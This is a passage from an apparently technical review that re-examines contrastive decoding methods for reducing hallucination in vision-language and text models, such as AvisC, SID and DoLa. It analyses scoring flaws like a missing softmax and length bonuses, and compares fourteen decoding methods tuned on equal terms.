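A contrast pass could produce a high share of positive margins without adding any information about the image. Suppose it gave all five options the same logit. Each option's shift would then be its original logit minus a constant, and the margin would equal the true object's original lead over the average false option. That lead should be positive on nearly every question for a model that already gets 71% of the images right. The contrast pass would only have the same effect as setting the temperature to 0.5.

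Li and colleagues noted the same equivalence for text. With a uniform contrast pass, their method becomes ordinary beam search on the original model. When they tried it on summarisation, the uniform pass scored better than a contrast pass from a smaller model, so subtracting the smaller model's predictions made the summaries worse.

CONCOR's majority vote magnifies the effect of a lower temperature. Suppose a model gives the true option a probability of 55% in every ordering, and the other four 25%, 10%, 5% and 5%. Sampling gets at least three of five answers right, and so passes the question, 59% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the true option's probability rises to 80% and the pass rate to 94%, although the ranking of the options and how the model processes the image are unchanged.

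There are two reasons to suspect that AvisC works partly in this way. Woo and colleagues found that its contrast pass often splits "Yes" and "No" almost evenly. The pattern of its shifts also fits. On the questions AvisC corrected, the true option rose by an average of 17.4 logits, the strongest false option by 16.2 and the other false options by 14.5. The shared rise of at least 14 logits doesn't affect the choice among the five options, although it could make answers other than a letter rarer. But the strongest false option also gained 1.7 logits relative to the weaker ones, and a lower temperature would shift them in the same direction.

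SID shows the opposite pattern. On the questions it corrected, the strongest false option fell by 0.64, while the other false options rose by only 0.03. This comparison is somewhat biased in SID's favour, because a question is more likely to be corrected if its strongest false option happens to fall. However, SID's loss of accuracy at an alpha of 3 also suggests that it reorders the options, sometimes correcting answers and sometimes introducing errors, since a lower temperature alone would rarely make a model with 71% accuracy less accurate.

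Greedy accuracy would help separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues don't report it, although the logits they recorded should be enough to calculate it. AvisC's 87.2% at an alpha of 3 could be well above what greedy decoding achieves without contrast, or about the same. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether the cut-off was on when they sampled answers in the main tests.

Contrast could also improve accuracy by reducing a preference for a particular letter. A contrast pass that receives little of the image would keep a general preference for "A", and subtracting that pass would weaken the preference. The answers would improve even though the model interprets the image no better. The margin isn't affected, because it averages each object's shift over all five letters.

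### Other models and question formats

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a larger LLaVA-1.5 and on two sizes of InstructBLIP. They also wrote 200 questions with two to four true options each. The table gives accuracy at an alpha of 1.

| Model and question type | Direct sampling | VCD | ICD | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, single answer | 71.1% | 69.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
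| LLaVA-1.5 13B, single answer | 87.2% | 85.1% | 87.7% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B, single answer | 47.2% | 41.2% | 41.7% | 50.1% | 71.3% |
| InstructBLIP 13B, single answer | 21.8% | 20.6% | 12.8% | 31.6% | 39.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, multiple answers | 88.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, multiple answers | 82.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| InstructBLIP 7B, multiple answers | 87.0% | 85.5% | 82.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
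| InstructBLIP 13B, multiple answers | 52.5% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 64.5% | 89.5% |

SID and AvisC improved accuracy in every row, and AvisC always had the largest average margin. VCD never improved accuracy. ICD helped both LLaVA models on single-answer questions but hurt both InstructBLIP models, and on InstructBLIP 13B its margin was positive for only 5.6% of those questions. The implementation may explain the difference. On LLaVA, the misleading instruction replaced the system prompt. On InstructBLIP, it went only to the module that selects information from the image, so the language model's own prompt stayed the same.

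In five of the 32 tests, the average margin was positive but accuracy fell. All five used VCD or ICD. With VCD on LLaVA-1.5 13B, for example, the margin was 0.178 and single-answer accuracy dropped from 87.2% to 85.1%.

The multiple-answer scores are weaker evidence because the marking is lenient. An answer counts as correct if it names at least one true object and no false ones, so a model can raise its score by naming fewer objects. Always answering "A" would score 66.5%, because "A" stands for a true object in at least three of the five orderings whenever a question has three or four true options.

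With LLaVA-1.5 7B, the methods ranked in the same order on images from Open Images and Objects365 as on MSCOCO. AvisC did best, followed by SID, ICD, direct sampling and VCD. On Objects365, AvisC raised accuracy from 54.6% to 69.2%. MSCOCO's annotations also miss some objects, so a "false" option may be in the picture. To test the effect of these gaps, Chen and colleagues deleted a further 10% or 20% of the annotations and rebuilt the questions. The order of the average margins stayed the same in every version.

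### True and false "yes" answers on POPE

Chen and colleagues also examined how older benchmarks can mislead. They compared LLaVA-1.5 7B's recall and false-yes rate under each method on POPE's 9,000 MSCOCO questions. Their runs used sampling, but the last row comes from Bendre and colleagues' greedy run with the same model.

| Decoding | Recall | False-yes rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
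| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
| Greedy, no contrast | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% |

VCD and SID raised both rates, as a push towards "yes" would. AvisC was the only contrastive method to improve both, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that it genuinely suppresses hallucination. But greedy decoding improved both by more, without a contrast pass. Less random sampling can reduce both kinds of error, so an improvement in both rates could come from either better grounding or a lower temperature. The two groups may have used slightly different prompts, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little.

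Woo and colleagues' original results leave the same doubt. With a prompt asking for one-word answers, AvisC raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy over sampling on all nine POPE sets, by 0.9 to 4.5 points. But on the six sets from MSCOCO and GQA, it scored 0.5 to 2.4 points below what Yin and colleagues measured for greedy decoding without contrast. Other researchers also haven't always reproduced AvisC's gain over sampling. *DICA* (2026) reports 78.2% for AvisC on MSCOCO popular with LLaVA-1.5, compared with 82.0% for sampling.

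### The cut-off and the opening of a caption

Chen and colleagues ran all four methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B with the cut-off (beta = 0.1) and without it (beta = 0). For every method, the cut-off reduced the CHAIR score for AMBER captions and raised F1 on POPE. The contrast pass was the same in both runs, so the cut-off must have caused the improvement. They did not test the cut-off alone, so we don't know how much the contrast added. The AMBER runs also used top-p and top-k sampling, so even the version without the cut-off dropped some improbable tokens.

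Captions are also difficult to compare because a method changes every word, not only the names of objects. VCD, ICD, SID, AvisC and a fifth contrastive method all produced a larger share of descriptive words than ordinary sampling. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues took 120 images for which the model's first sentence contained no hallucinated object. They added either neutral filler or a passage of colours and other descriptive words that named no new object, then let the model continue by ordinary sampling.

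After the neutral passage, 24 of the 120 continuations contained a hallucinated object, compared with 38 after the descriptive one, although the continuations compared for each image were the same length. The share of object mentions that were wrong barely changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%. But the model mentioned 195 objects after the descriptive passage and 135 after the neutral one, so it had more chances to be wrong. A contrastive method could likewise raise or lower CHAIR-S by changing how many objects the model mentions, without making each mention more reliable.

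This may explain why AvisC did so well on CONCOR but not in captions. On AMBER, 46.4% of responses sampled without contrast contained a hallucination, compared with 39.0% for SID, 40.2% for ICD, 46.4% for VCD and 48.0% for AvisC. Chen and colleagues then had the ordinary model continue caption openings generated with each method. AvisC's openings raised the hallucination rate in the rest of the caption from 21.3% to 23.3%, while the other methods' openings raised it to about 22.5%. These differences are small and reported without confidence intervals.

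Woo and colleagues found that AvisC reduced the share of AMBER responses with hallucinations from 31.0% to 25.6%. They limited responses to 64 tokens and used an alpha of 2.5, while Chen and colleagues allowed 256 tokens with an alpha of 1. AvisC may therefore help more in short captions, though no experiment has varied the length alone.

### The claim that contrast carries no signal

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the contrast contains no signal specific to hallucination. Their best evidence is for VCD, where CONCOR reaches the same conclusion, at least on LLaVA-1.5 7B. For SID, the two studies differ more in what they require a correction to do than in their measurements.

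In Bendre and colleagues' POPE analysis, SID pushed correct "yes" answers further towards "yes" by an average of 3.11 logits and hallucinated ones by 1.61. They count this as a failure, because a hallucinated "yes" needs a push towards "no". SID's AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.52 for VCD and 0.64 for ICD. The same pushes could help in a five-option question, where the choice depends only on which object gains more and not on whether "yes" leads "no". A present object that gains 3.11 would then move ahead of an absent one that gains 1.61.

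SID has the same tendency in captions, where object names also compete. The table shows its average shift for object words among the ten most probable tokens. One version of Bendre and colleagues' paper includes a third model, InternVL3-8B, and reports larger shifts for LLaVA than the averages of 0.22 and 0.11 in the other version.

| Model | Objects in the image | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
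| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +0.51 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.57 | +0.23 |
| InternVL3-8B | +1.08 | +0.43 |

SID favoured real objects over hallucinated ones on all three models, so contrast can sometimes separate the two, but the separation may come from confidence the model already had. Ranking the "yes" answers by their original lead alone gave an AUC of 0.86, well above SID's 0.69. Replacing SID's shifts with a constant equal to their average raised POPE accuracy from 85.9% to 86.4%, so varying the shift from question to question did not help there.

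*BTS* has similar evidence for a contrast pass with no image. It measures how much the image raises the log-probability of the model's chosen answer, and treats a small rise, or a fall, as a warning of error. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, this measure predicted wrong POPE answers with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.81, depending on the version, and hallucinated "yes" answers with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.91. But the measure includes the probability from the original pass, which *BTS* doesn't test alone, so it is unclear how much the contrast pass contributed.

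The best evidence that SID does more than reduce randomness comes from comparisons with greedy decoding. In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, adding SID to greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5 lowered CHAIR-S from 50.9% to 48.0% and raised accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 79.1% to 81.8%. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the false-yes rate fell from about 31% to 21%, while recall fell from 89% to 85%. Yin and colleagues, however, found that SID raised the false-yes rate in every greedy comparison. Their version of SID kept random image tokens, and their model answered "yes" less often without SID, so either difference could explain the conflicting results.

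*Revisit What You See* (2025) also compares SID with greedy decoding on POPE, for three models. On the MSCOCO questions, SID raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points for one model and by 2.1 to 2.9 for another, but lowered it by 1.5 to 2.0 for the third. Because the questions are yes/no, a change in how often the models answer yes could explain the gains. It can't explain the lower CHAIR-S, which is measured on captions, but Bendre and colleagues found the opposite in captions with their random-token version. A direct test would be to run both versions of SID on the same images with greedy decoding.

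## Layer contrast in text models: DoLa on ten models

Unlike the visual methods, which need an image to damage or withhold, DoLa works on text alone and takes its contrast pass from an earlier layer of the same run. Chuang and colleagues tested it only on the original LLaMA models (Llama 1). In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran DoLa on ten models from seven families and found that Chuang and colleagues' multiple-choice scores depended on the length of the answers. For most of the ten models, DoLa made little difference or lowered the score.

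### How DoLa chooses a token

DoLa reads earlier layers through the model's output stage, or output head, which converts a layer's vector for the current position into one logit per token in the vocabulary. For each new token, DoLa does the following:

1. It runs the model once and keeps the vectors from a set of candidate layers.
2. It applies the output head and the softmax to each of them, which gives one probability distribution per layer.
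3. It measures how far each distribution is from that of the last layer, and picks the layer that differs most.
4. It applies the plausibility cut-off to the last layer's probabilities, with beta at 0.1.
5. It scores each remaining token by the log of its last-layer probability divided by its probability in the chosen layer.
6. It applies the softmax to these scores and picks a token, usually the top one.

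The measure in step 3 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ × sum of p × log(p / m) + ½ × sum of q × log(q / m)

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they share no tokens.

The table applies the steps to the question about the capital of Washington State, with invented probabilities and only three possible tokens.

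| Token | Layer 8 | Layer 24 | Last layer | Last layer ÷ layer 8 | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 5% | 30% | 40% | 8.0 | 87% |
| Seattle | 50% | 52% | 50% | 1.0 | 11% |
| Spokane | 45% | 18% | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |

The divergence from the last layer is 0.14 for layer 8 and 0.01 for layer 24, so DoLa picks layer 8. All three tokens pass the 5% cut-off. The softmax of a log ratio is the ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios, so "Olympia" gets a probability of 8.0/9.2, or 87%. Greedy decoding without DoLa would have produced "Seattle".

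Chuang and colleagues chose the most different layer because of a pattern they saw in Llama 1 7B. When the model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing up to the last few layers. Its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, hardly changed after the middle layers. A large change in the late layers could therefore mark where the model adds factual knowledge.

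For the 7B model, Chuang and colleagues split the 32 layers into a lower and an upper half, used a validation set to choose one half, and took only its even-numbered layers as candidates. The choice for each token may therefore be less flexible than it sounds. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) found that DoLa picked layer 16, the lowest one available, more than 80% of the time when they ran Llama 1 7B on TruthfulQA.

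### Results on ten models

Da Silva and colleagues tested models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA and on the news part of FACTOR. For each model, they first tried four ranges of candidate layers with beta at 0.1, then kept the best range and tried six values of beta from 0 to 0.9. The table gives each model's best result, selected by MC1 for TruthfulQA and by accuracy for FACTOR.

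| Model | MC1, baseline | MC1, DoLa | MC2, baseline | MC2, DoLa | FACTOR, baseline | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 41% | 52% | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 37% | 52% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 43% | 44% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 49% | 49% | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 48% | 48% | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% | 25% | 40% | 40% | 67% | 67% |
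| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 58% | 51% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% | 54% | 54% | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% | 56% | 56% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 63% | 46% | 82% | 82% |

Only Llama 1 7B improved clearly on both benchmarks, gaining about 50 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions on MC1. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR, and Qwen 2 72B lost about 41 questions on MC1. Da Silva and colleagues picked the settings on the same questions they used for scoring, which favors DoLa. But they didn't try every layer range with every beta, so they may have missed a better combination.

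Some of the baselines are uncertain. For Llama 3 70B, a more detailed table in the appendix gives a baseline MC1 of 36.8% and a DoLa score of 35.4%. The 35% baseline above seems to be the DoLa score, so DoLa probably made the model slightly worse. The appendix also gives a lower baseline for Qwen 2 7B, 35.5%, but the MC1, MC2 and MC3 scores for that baseline exactly match those of one DoLa run, which suggests a copying error. The two baselines for Llama 2 70B differ by about two points.

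The best beta on TruthfulQA was 0 for seven of the ten models, which means no cut-off. With the original value of 0.1, Llama 1 7B scored 25.5% on MC1, just below its baseline of 25.7%, and Llama 3 8B fell from 32.0% to 29.1%. A cut-off can lower scores here because the model scores answers it did not write. If one word of a true answer falls below the cut-off, a score of minus infinity for that word would rule out the whole answer. Chuang and colleagues used −1000 instead, but a single such word still outweighs everything else in the sum.

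A beta of 0 would be a poor choice for writing text because it removes the cut-off that stops the contrast from promoting absurd tokens. It also doesn't suit other multiple-choice tests. On FACTOR, Pythia scored 28% with beta at 0, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 48% with beta at 0.25. The best layers also differed between benchmarks. For Llama 1 7B, they were in the upper half for TruthfulQA and the lower half for FACTOR.

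### Scores that depend on length

A program usually scores an answer in a multiple-choice test by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's log ratios from step 5 and left out the softmax in step 6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, but a token's log ratio is positive whenever the last layer gives the token a higher probability than the early layer does, so each extra token can raise an answer's total.

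Suppose, as an extreme case, that an early layer gives all 32,000 tokens in Llama 1's vocabulary the same probability. Each log ratio is then the token's ordinary log-probability plus 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,000. The softmax removes this constant and returns the last layer's probabilities, so the contrast has no effect. Without the softmax, the constant remains and adds 10.4 to the total for every token.

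In this example, the question is what happens if someone swallows a seed. The true answer is "It passes through your digestive system", and the false one is "A plant grows". The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | True answer, 6 tokens | False answer, 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token | 20% | 30% |
| Ordinary score | −9.7 | −3.6 |
| DoLa without the softmax | 52.6 | 27.5 |
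| DoLa with the softmax | −9.7 | −3.6 |

Ordinary scoring gives the false answer a higher score, and the true one gets only 0.2% of the probability that MC2 divides among the options. Without the softmax, the true answer scores higher and gets almost 100%. The early layer contributes only a bonus for length.

Ordinary scores also depend on length, in the opposite direction, since each extra token makes a text less probable. Correcting for that might be reasonable, but then the baseline should get the same correction. Da Silva and colleagues tested this with a baseline that gives longer texts higher scores without using an early layer. They shifted the last layer's logits so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax. The table compares MC2 scores for eight of the ten models.

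| Model | Baseline | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Baseline with length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 40.6% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2% | 52.5% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4% | 43.9% | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 48.8% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 48.2% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6% | 39.5% | 61.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.2% | 55.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
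| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6% | 46.0% | 57.0% | 68.0% |

Leaving out the softmax added at least 7 points to DoLa's score for every model in the table. For Llama 1 7B, it nearly doubled the gain over the baseline, from 11 points to 21. The length bonus alone produced similar scores for most models, and its MC1 scores were higher than those of DoLa without the softmax for all ten. Da Silva and colleagues chose a bonus of 20 because it gave the largest improvement on these questions, so the exact scores are somewhat inflated. But a length bonus could only help if TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer than its false ones.

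The original results show signs of the same problem. Chuang and colleagues reported MC2 gains of 13 to 23 points for four Llama 1 models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. All four ended up with MC2 scores between 62% and 65%, whatever their baseline. On MC1, the 7B model gained 6.6 points, but the three larger models changed by only −1.2 to +0.6 points.

The missing softmax doesn't explain every gain. Llama 1 7B still improved on all three TruthfulQA measures with correct scoring, though only with beta at 0. On FACTOR, its gain was about as large with the softmax as without it, probably because the four continuations are usually of similar length. The softmax also never changes which token ranks first, so omitting it can't affect text generated with greedy decoding and can't explain the 12 to 17 point gains on written TruthfulQA answers.

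In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators describe another potential flaw in the multiple-choice form, which could inflate scores, and recommend a corrected version. They found that models scored much the same on both versions, so they consider past results on the old one likely to be valid. Their comparison concerns the questions, so a program that omits the softmax would still produce misleading scores.

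### Whether right and wrong answers rise together

Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa fails because correct and incorrect answers become more probable at the same layer. They applied the output head at every layer for the TruthfulQA questions and tracked the average probability of each kind of answer. Both probabilities stayed low through the early layers and started to rise at the same layer. Earlier layers have little information about which answer is right, so subtracting their predictions should achieve little.

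The formula makes this more precise. With DoLa, the correct token's lead over the incorrect one, in log-probability, becomes

new lead = lead in the last layer − lead in the early layer

When the early layer gives the tokens equal probability, the lead stays the same. This closely fits the results for Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, whose MC2 scores with and without DoLa differ by at most 0.05 points when the scoring is correct and there is no cut-off. It also explains why the same models gain so much without the softmax, because an early layer that spreads its probability evenly adds a similar bonus to every token.

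But the explanation doesn't account for the other models. Da Silva and colleagues show the same joint rise in Llama 1 7B and Pythia, the two models that DoLa helped on TruthfulQA. The explanation also doesn't predict the losses of Qwen 2 72B, whose MC1 fell from 44% to 33% when the contrast ran without a cut-off. If the early layers had held no information, its score would have stayed the same. The formula suggests that they already favoured the right answers and that DoLa subtracted this preference. In Llama 1 7B, the early layers may have favoured the wrong answers. The layer at which both probabilities start to rise doesn't show which answers the early layers favour. A better test would measure how strongly the early layer favours right or wrong answers on each question and check whether this predicts which answers DoLa changes.

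It is also unclear why the models differ. Many recent models go through a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text, which might have changed how their layers build up an answer. But Da Silva and colleagues checked saved versions of OLMo and found the joint rise after only 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage. Another possibility is the amount of training, since Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 1 7B on a trillion, while the other models with published figures were trained on at least two trillion. However, OLMo showed the joint rise after less training than either Pythia or Llama 1 7B had, which is evidence against a simple effect of training length, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

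### Later papers with higher scores

In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report an MC2 of 64.6% for DoLa on Llama 3 8B, far above the 48.8% that Da Silva and colleagues measured. But greedy decoding scored 64.1% in the same *LayerCake* table, so DoLa's gain was only 0.5 percentage points.

| Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues: baseline | 32.0% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
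| Da Silva and colleagues: DoLa with softmax | 31.7% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| Da Silva and colleagues: DoLa without softmax | 33.2% | 63.4% | 32.1% |
| Da Silva and colleagues: baseline with length bonus | 34.3% | 64.9% | 32.8% |
| Wu and colleagues: greedy | 34.7% | 64.1% | 33.3% |
| Wu and colleagues: DoLa | 34.2% | 64.6% | 32.9% |

Wu and colleagues' greedy scores are within a point of the baseline with the length bonus on all three measures, and 15 points above the ordinary baseline on MC2. The pattern is much the same for Llama 2 7B. The most likely reason is that Wu and colleagues' program summed raw logits for both greedy decoding and DoLa. They took their scoring procedure from *SLED* (2024), whose code is based on DoLa's, according to Zhang, Juan and colleagues. A different prompt could also raise the baseline, but probably wouldn't match all three scores so closely.

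Sakai and colleagues do report large gains from DoLa on recent models. MC2 rose from 49.1% to 57.4% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 48.0% to 56.3% on the same version of Mistral 7B that Da Silva and colleagues used. They say they followed DoLa's evaluation protocol but don't say whether they applied the softmax.

They tested three other ways of choosing the early layer, all based on attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. The first picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's, and the other two pick the layer with the most widely spread or the most concentrated attention. On Mistral and Llama 3.1, all four rules scored within 0.2 points of one another on every TruthfulQA measure. Such close scores would make sense if the early layers were all about equally uninformative. But a correctly scored contrast with an uninformative layer gives the baseline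 score, so an 8-point gain would have to come from the cut-off or from a missing softmax. Da Silva and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.1 changed Mistral's MC2 by only 0.3 points, which makes the missing softmax the more likely cause.

The choice of layer mattered more in the older models. For Llama 1 7B, picking the layer with the most concentrated attention gave an MC2 of 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa. The same doubt about scoring applies to this gain. On FACTOR, where length probably matters less, the attention rules stayed within about two points of DoLa for the six main models. All four methods made Gemma 2 2B much less accurate on FACTOR. With DoLa, its accuracy fell from 67.7% to 46.5% on news and from 52.4% to 40.4% on Wikipedia text.

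### Written answers compared with greedy decoding

Tests in which the model writes its own answers avoid the problem of summing scores. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests greedy decoding, DoLa, SLED and its own method, ActLCD, on five newer models. SLED compares the last layer's logits with those of earlier layers and uses the differences to adjust the final scores. ActLCD applies DoLa's contrast only at some tokens. A small network, trained with reinforcement learning on labelled examples, selects these tokens, while the language model itself stays unchanged.

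The table gives the share of TruthfulQA answers that GPT-4o-mini judged truthful, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Truthful: greedy | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD | GSM8K: greedy | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% | 46.8% | 41.3% | 52.7% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 56.7% | 63.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 64.3% | 59.2% | 62.1% | 68.9% | 60.1% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 64.1% |
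| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 58.4% | 66.2% | 58.8% | 71.8% | 53.2% | 51.1% | 53.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.1% | 61.4% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 53.0% | 53.9% | 51.5% | 60.5% | 70.4% | 66.2% | 69.0% | 70.8% |

DoLa made three of the five models clearly more truthful, so its benefits aren't limited to old models or to faulty scoring. It also made GLM-4 less truthful and lowered the GSM8K scores of four models. On StrategyQA, which tests reasoning over several facts, it raised the scores of two models and lowered those of three. SLED scored within a point of greedy decoding on most of these tests.

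Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report a combined score for truthful and informative answers, on which DoLa gained up to 14 points. Most of the gain comes from informativeness. With Llama 3.1, the share of informative answers rose from 67% to 87%, which accounts for about three quarters of the 12.8-point gain. Their combined score is also easier to raise than the original one, because it multiplies the two overall percentages instead of counting the answers that are both truthful and informative. If a model replies "I have no comment" to half the questions and gives informative but false answers to the rest, it scores 25% by multiplication and 0% on the original score.

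Part of DoLa's effect on written answers may come from the repetition penalty used with it. DoLa tends to repeat earlier sentences, so Chuang and colleagues added a penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. TruthfulQA's usual prompt includes "I have no comment" as a sample answer, so if the penalty covers the prompt, it could discourage that reply by itself. DoLa's gain at 33 billion parameters came mainly from giving such replies less often, so a fair comparison would give greedy decoding the same penalty.

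DoLa had almost no effect when Wu and colleagues tested it with Llama 2 7B on three other sets of factual questions. Exact-match accuracy changed from 18.17% to 18.14% on Natural Questions, from 41.07% to 41.10% on TriviaQA and from 13.68% to 13.65% on HotpotQA. This fits the idea that the model's early layers add very little.

On 120 prompts from LongFact, which asks for long, detailed factual answers, DoLa changed the share of correct claims by less than one point for all five models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested. But Llama 3.1 gave fewer correct facts per answer with DoLa, about 107 compared with 118 under greedy decoding.

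ActLCD raised truthfulness, GSM8K and StrategyQA scores for all five models, by up to 13.5 points. Since DoLa often lowered the reasoning scores, where in the text the contrast is applied may matter a great deal. A simpler rule, which used the contrast only when the model was confident, did worse than greedy decoding on StrategyQA with Llama 3.1. It scored between 61.4% and 66.9% with three different thresholds, compared with 67.8% for greedy decoding and 75.3% for ActLCD. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on the same labels for another purpose, such as choosing between the top two tokens, so we can't tell how much of ActLCD's gain comes from the early layer and how much from the training.

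LayerCake also beat greedy decoding, but it gets its contrast from damaged attention instead of an earlier layer. One contrast pass suppresses most of the attention that the first five layers give to punctuation and the marker that opens the text. Another suppresses the attention that layers 5 to 16 give to the words that carry most of the meaning. LayerCake then averages the two contrasts. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 51.1% on TriviaQA and from 13.7% to 18.9% on HotpotQA. These gains are more informative than its TruthfulQA scores, which probably depend on answer length. LayerCake also needs more computation, since each contrast requires its own run through the model.

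Even DoLa can slow decoding by much more than the 8% first reported. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured slowdowns of 33% for Llama 3.1, 54% for Gemma 2 and 56% for GLM-4. These models have much larger vocabularies than Llama 1, so applying the output head to extra layers takes more computation.

All the benchmarks in these comparisons are in English, and all the models are decoder-only, which means that one stack of layers both processes the prompt and generates the answer. The results therefore don't show whether layer contrast works in other languages or in models such as FLAN-T5, which use a separate stack for each task. DoLa's effect varied so much between similar English-language models that a gain on one of them is weak evidence of a gain in another language or architecture.

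## Whether gains survive equal tuning: fourteen decoding methods and the min-p dispute

Many decoding methods have adjustable settings, such as a contrast strength, a cut-off or a range of layers, and researchers usually report the setting that scored best. Greedy decoding has nothing to adjust, so it is tested only once. A method tested at thirty settings can score higher by luck, or because its designers searched harder. Two re-examinations of text models show how much unequal tuning matters: a 2024 comparison of fourteen methods, and a dispute that began in 2025 over min-p, the sampler that uses the plausibility cut-off without contrast.

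### Fourteen methods on Llama 2

Earlier comparisons of decoding methods used models trained for a single task, such as translation. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on general-purpose models. Their main models were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and its chat version, which was trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences, a process known as alignment. They tuned each method separately for each dataset, and the tasks included coding, mathematics, summaries, translation and open-ended writing. (Shi, Han and colleagues, who designed context-aware decoding, are a different group.)

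To measure hallucination, they used FActScore on the chat model's biographies of 500 people.

| Method | How it chooses tokens | Settings tried | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the most probable token | 1 | 44.7% |
| Beam search | Extends several texts and keeps the most probable | 2 | 47.8% |
| Diverse beam search | Also penalises candidates that resemble each other | 4 | 47.3% |
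| Contrastive search | Penalises tokens whose internal representation is close to earlier text | 6 | 46.1% |
| Frustratingly simple decoding (FSD) | Penalises patterns already in the text | 6 | 46.1% |
| FSD-d | Same as FSD, but matches exact phrases | 6 | 46.9% |
| Contrastive decoding | Subtracts the logits of a 1.1-billion-parameter model | 5 | 46.1% |
| DoLa | Subtracts an earlier layer | 2 | 36.4% |
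| Temperature sampling | Samples at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 | 9 | 45.1% |
| Top-p | Samples from a set share of the probability | 5 | 44.8% |
| Top-k | Samples from a fixed number of tokens | 5 | 44.1% |
| Eta sampling | Uses a cut-off that depends on how widely the probability is spread | 5 | 46.8% |
| Mirostat | Adjusts top-k to hold predictability steady | 4 | 44.1% |
| Typical sampling | Keeps tokens about as surprising as the average | 4 | 46.6% |

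Shi and colleagues conclude that methods without random draws hallucinate less, because such methods took the top three places. But four of the six samplers scored above greedy decoding, so removing randomness wasn't enough by itself. Beam search, which needs no second model, gained 3.1 points over greedy decoding, more than twice the 1.4 points from contrastive decoding. The scores have no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise.

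DoLa's low score is weak evidence about layer contrast itself. Shi and colleagues read its output and found that it failed to stop properly, which can fill a biography with unsupported claims. The text was also repetitive. On a diversity scale where higher means less repetition, DoLa's news continuations with the chat model scored 47, while every other method scored between 86 and 93. Shi and colleagues didn't combine methods with repetition penalties, so DoLa probably ran without the penalty used in its original set-up.

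### One setting for every task

A chatbot has to answer many kinds of requests, so its developers can't tune the decoding method for each one. Shi and colleagues therefore also chose a single setting per method for all datasets. To average across tasks, they expressed each score as a percentage of the best score any method reached on that dataset.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, tuned per task | Llama 2 7B, one setting | Chat version, tuned per task | Chat version, one setting |
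|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Beam search | 81.0 | 80.7 | 96.4 | 95.0 |
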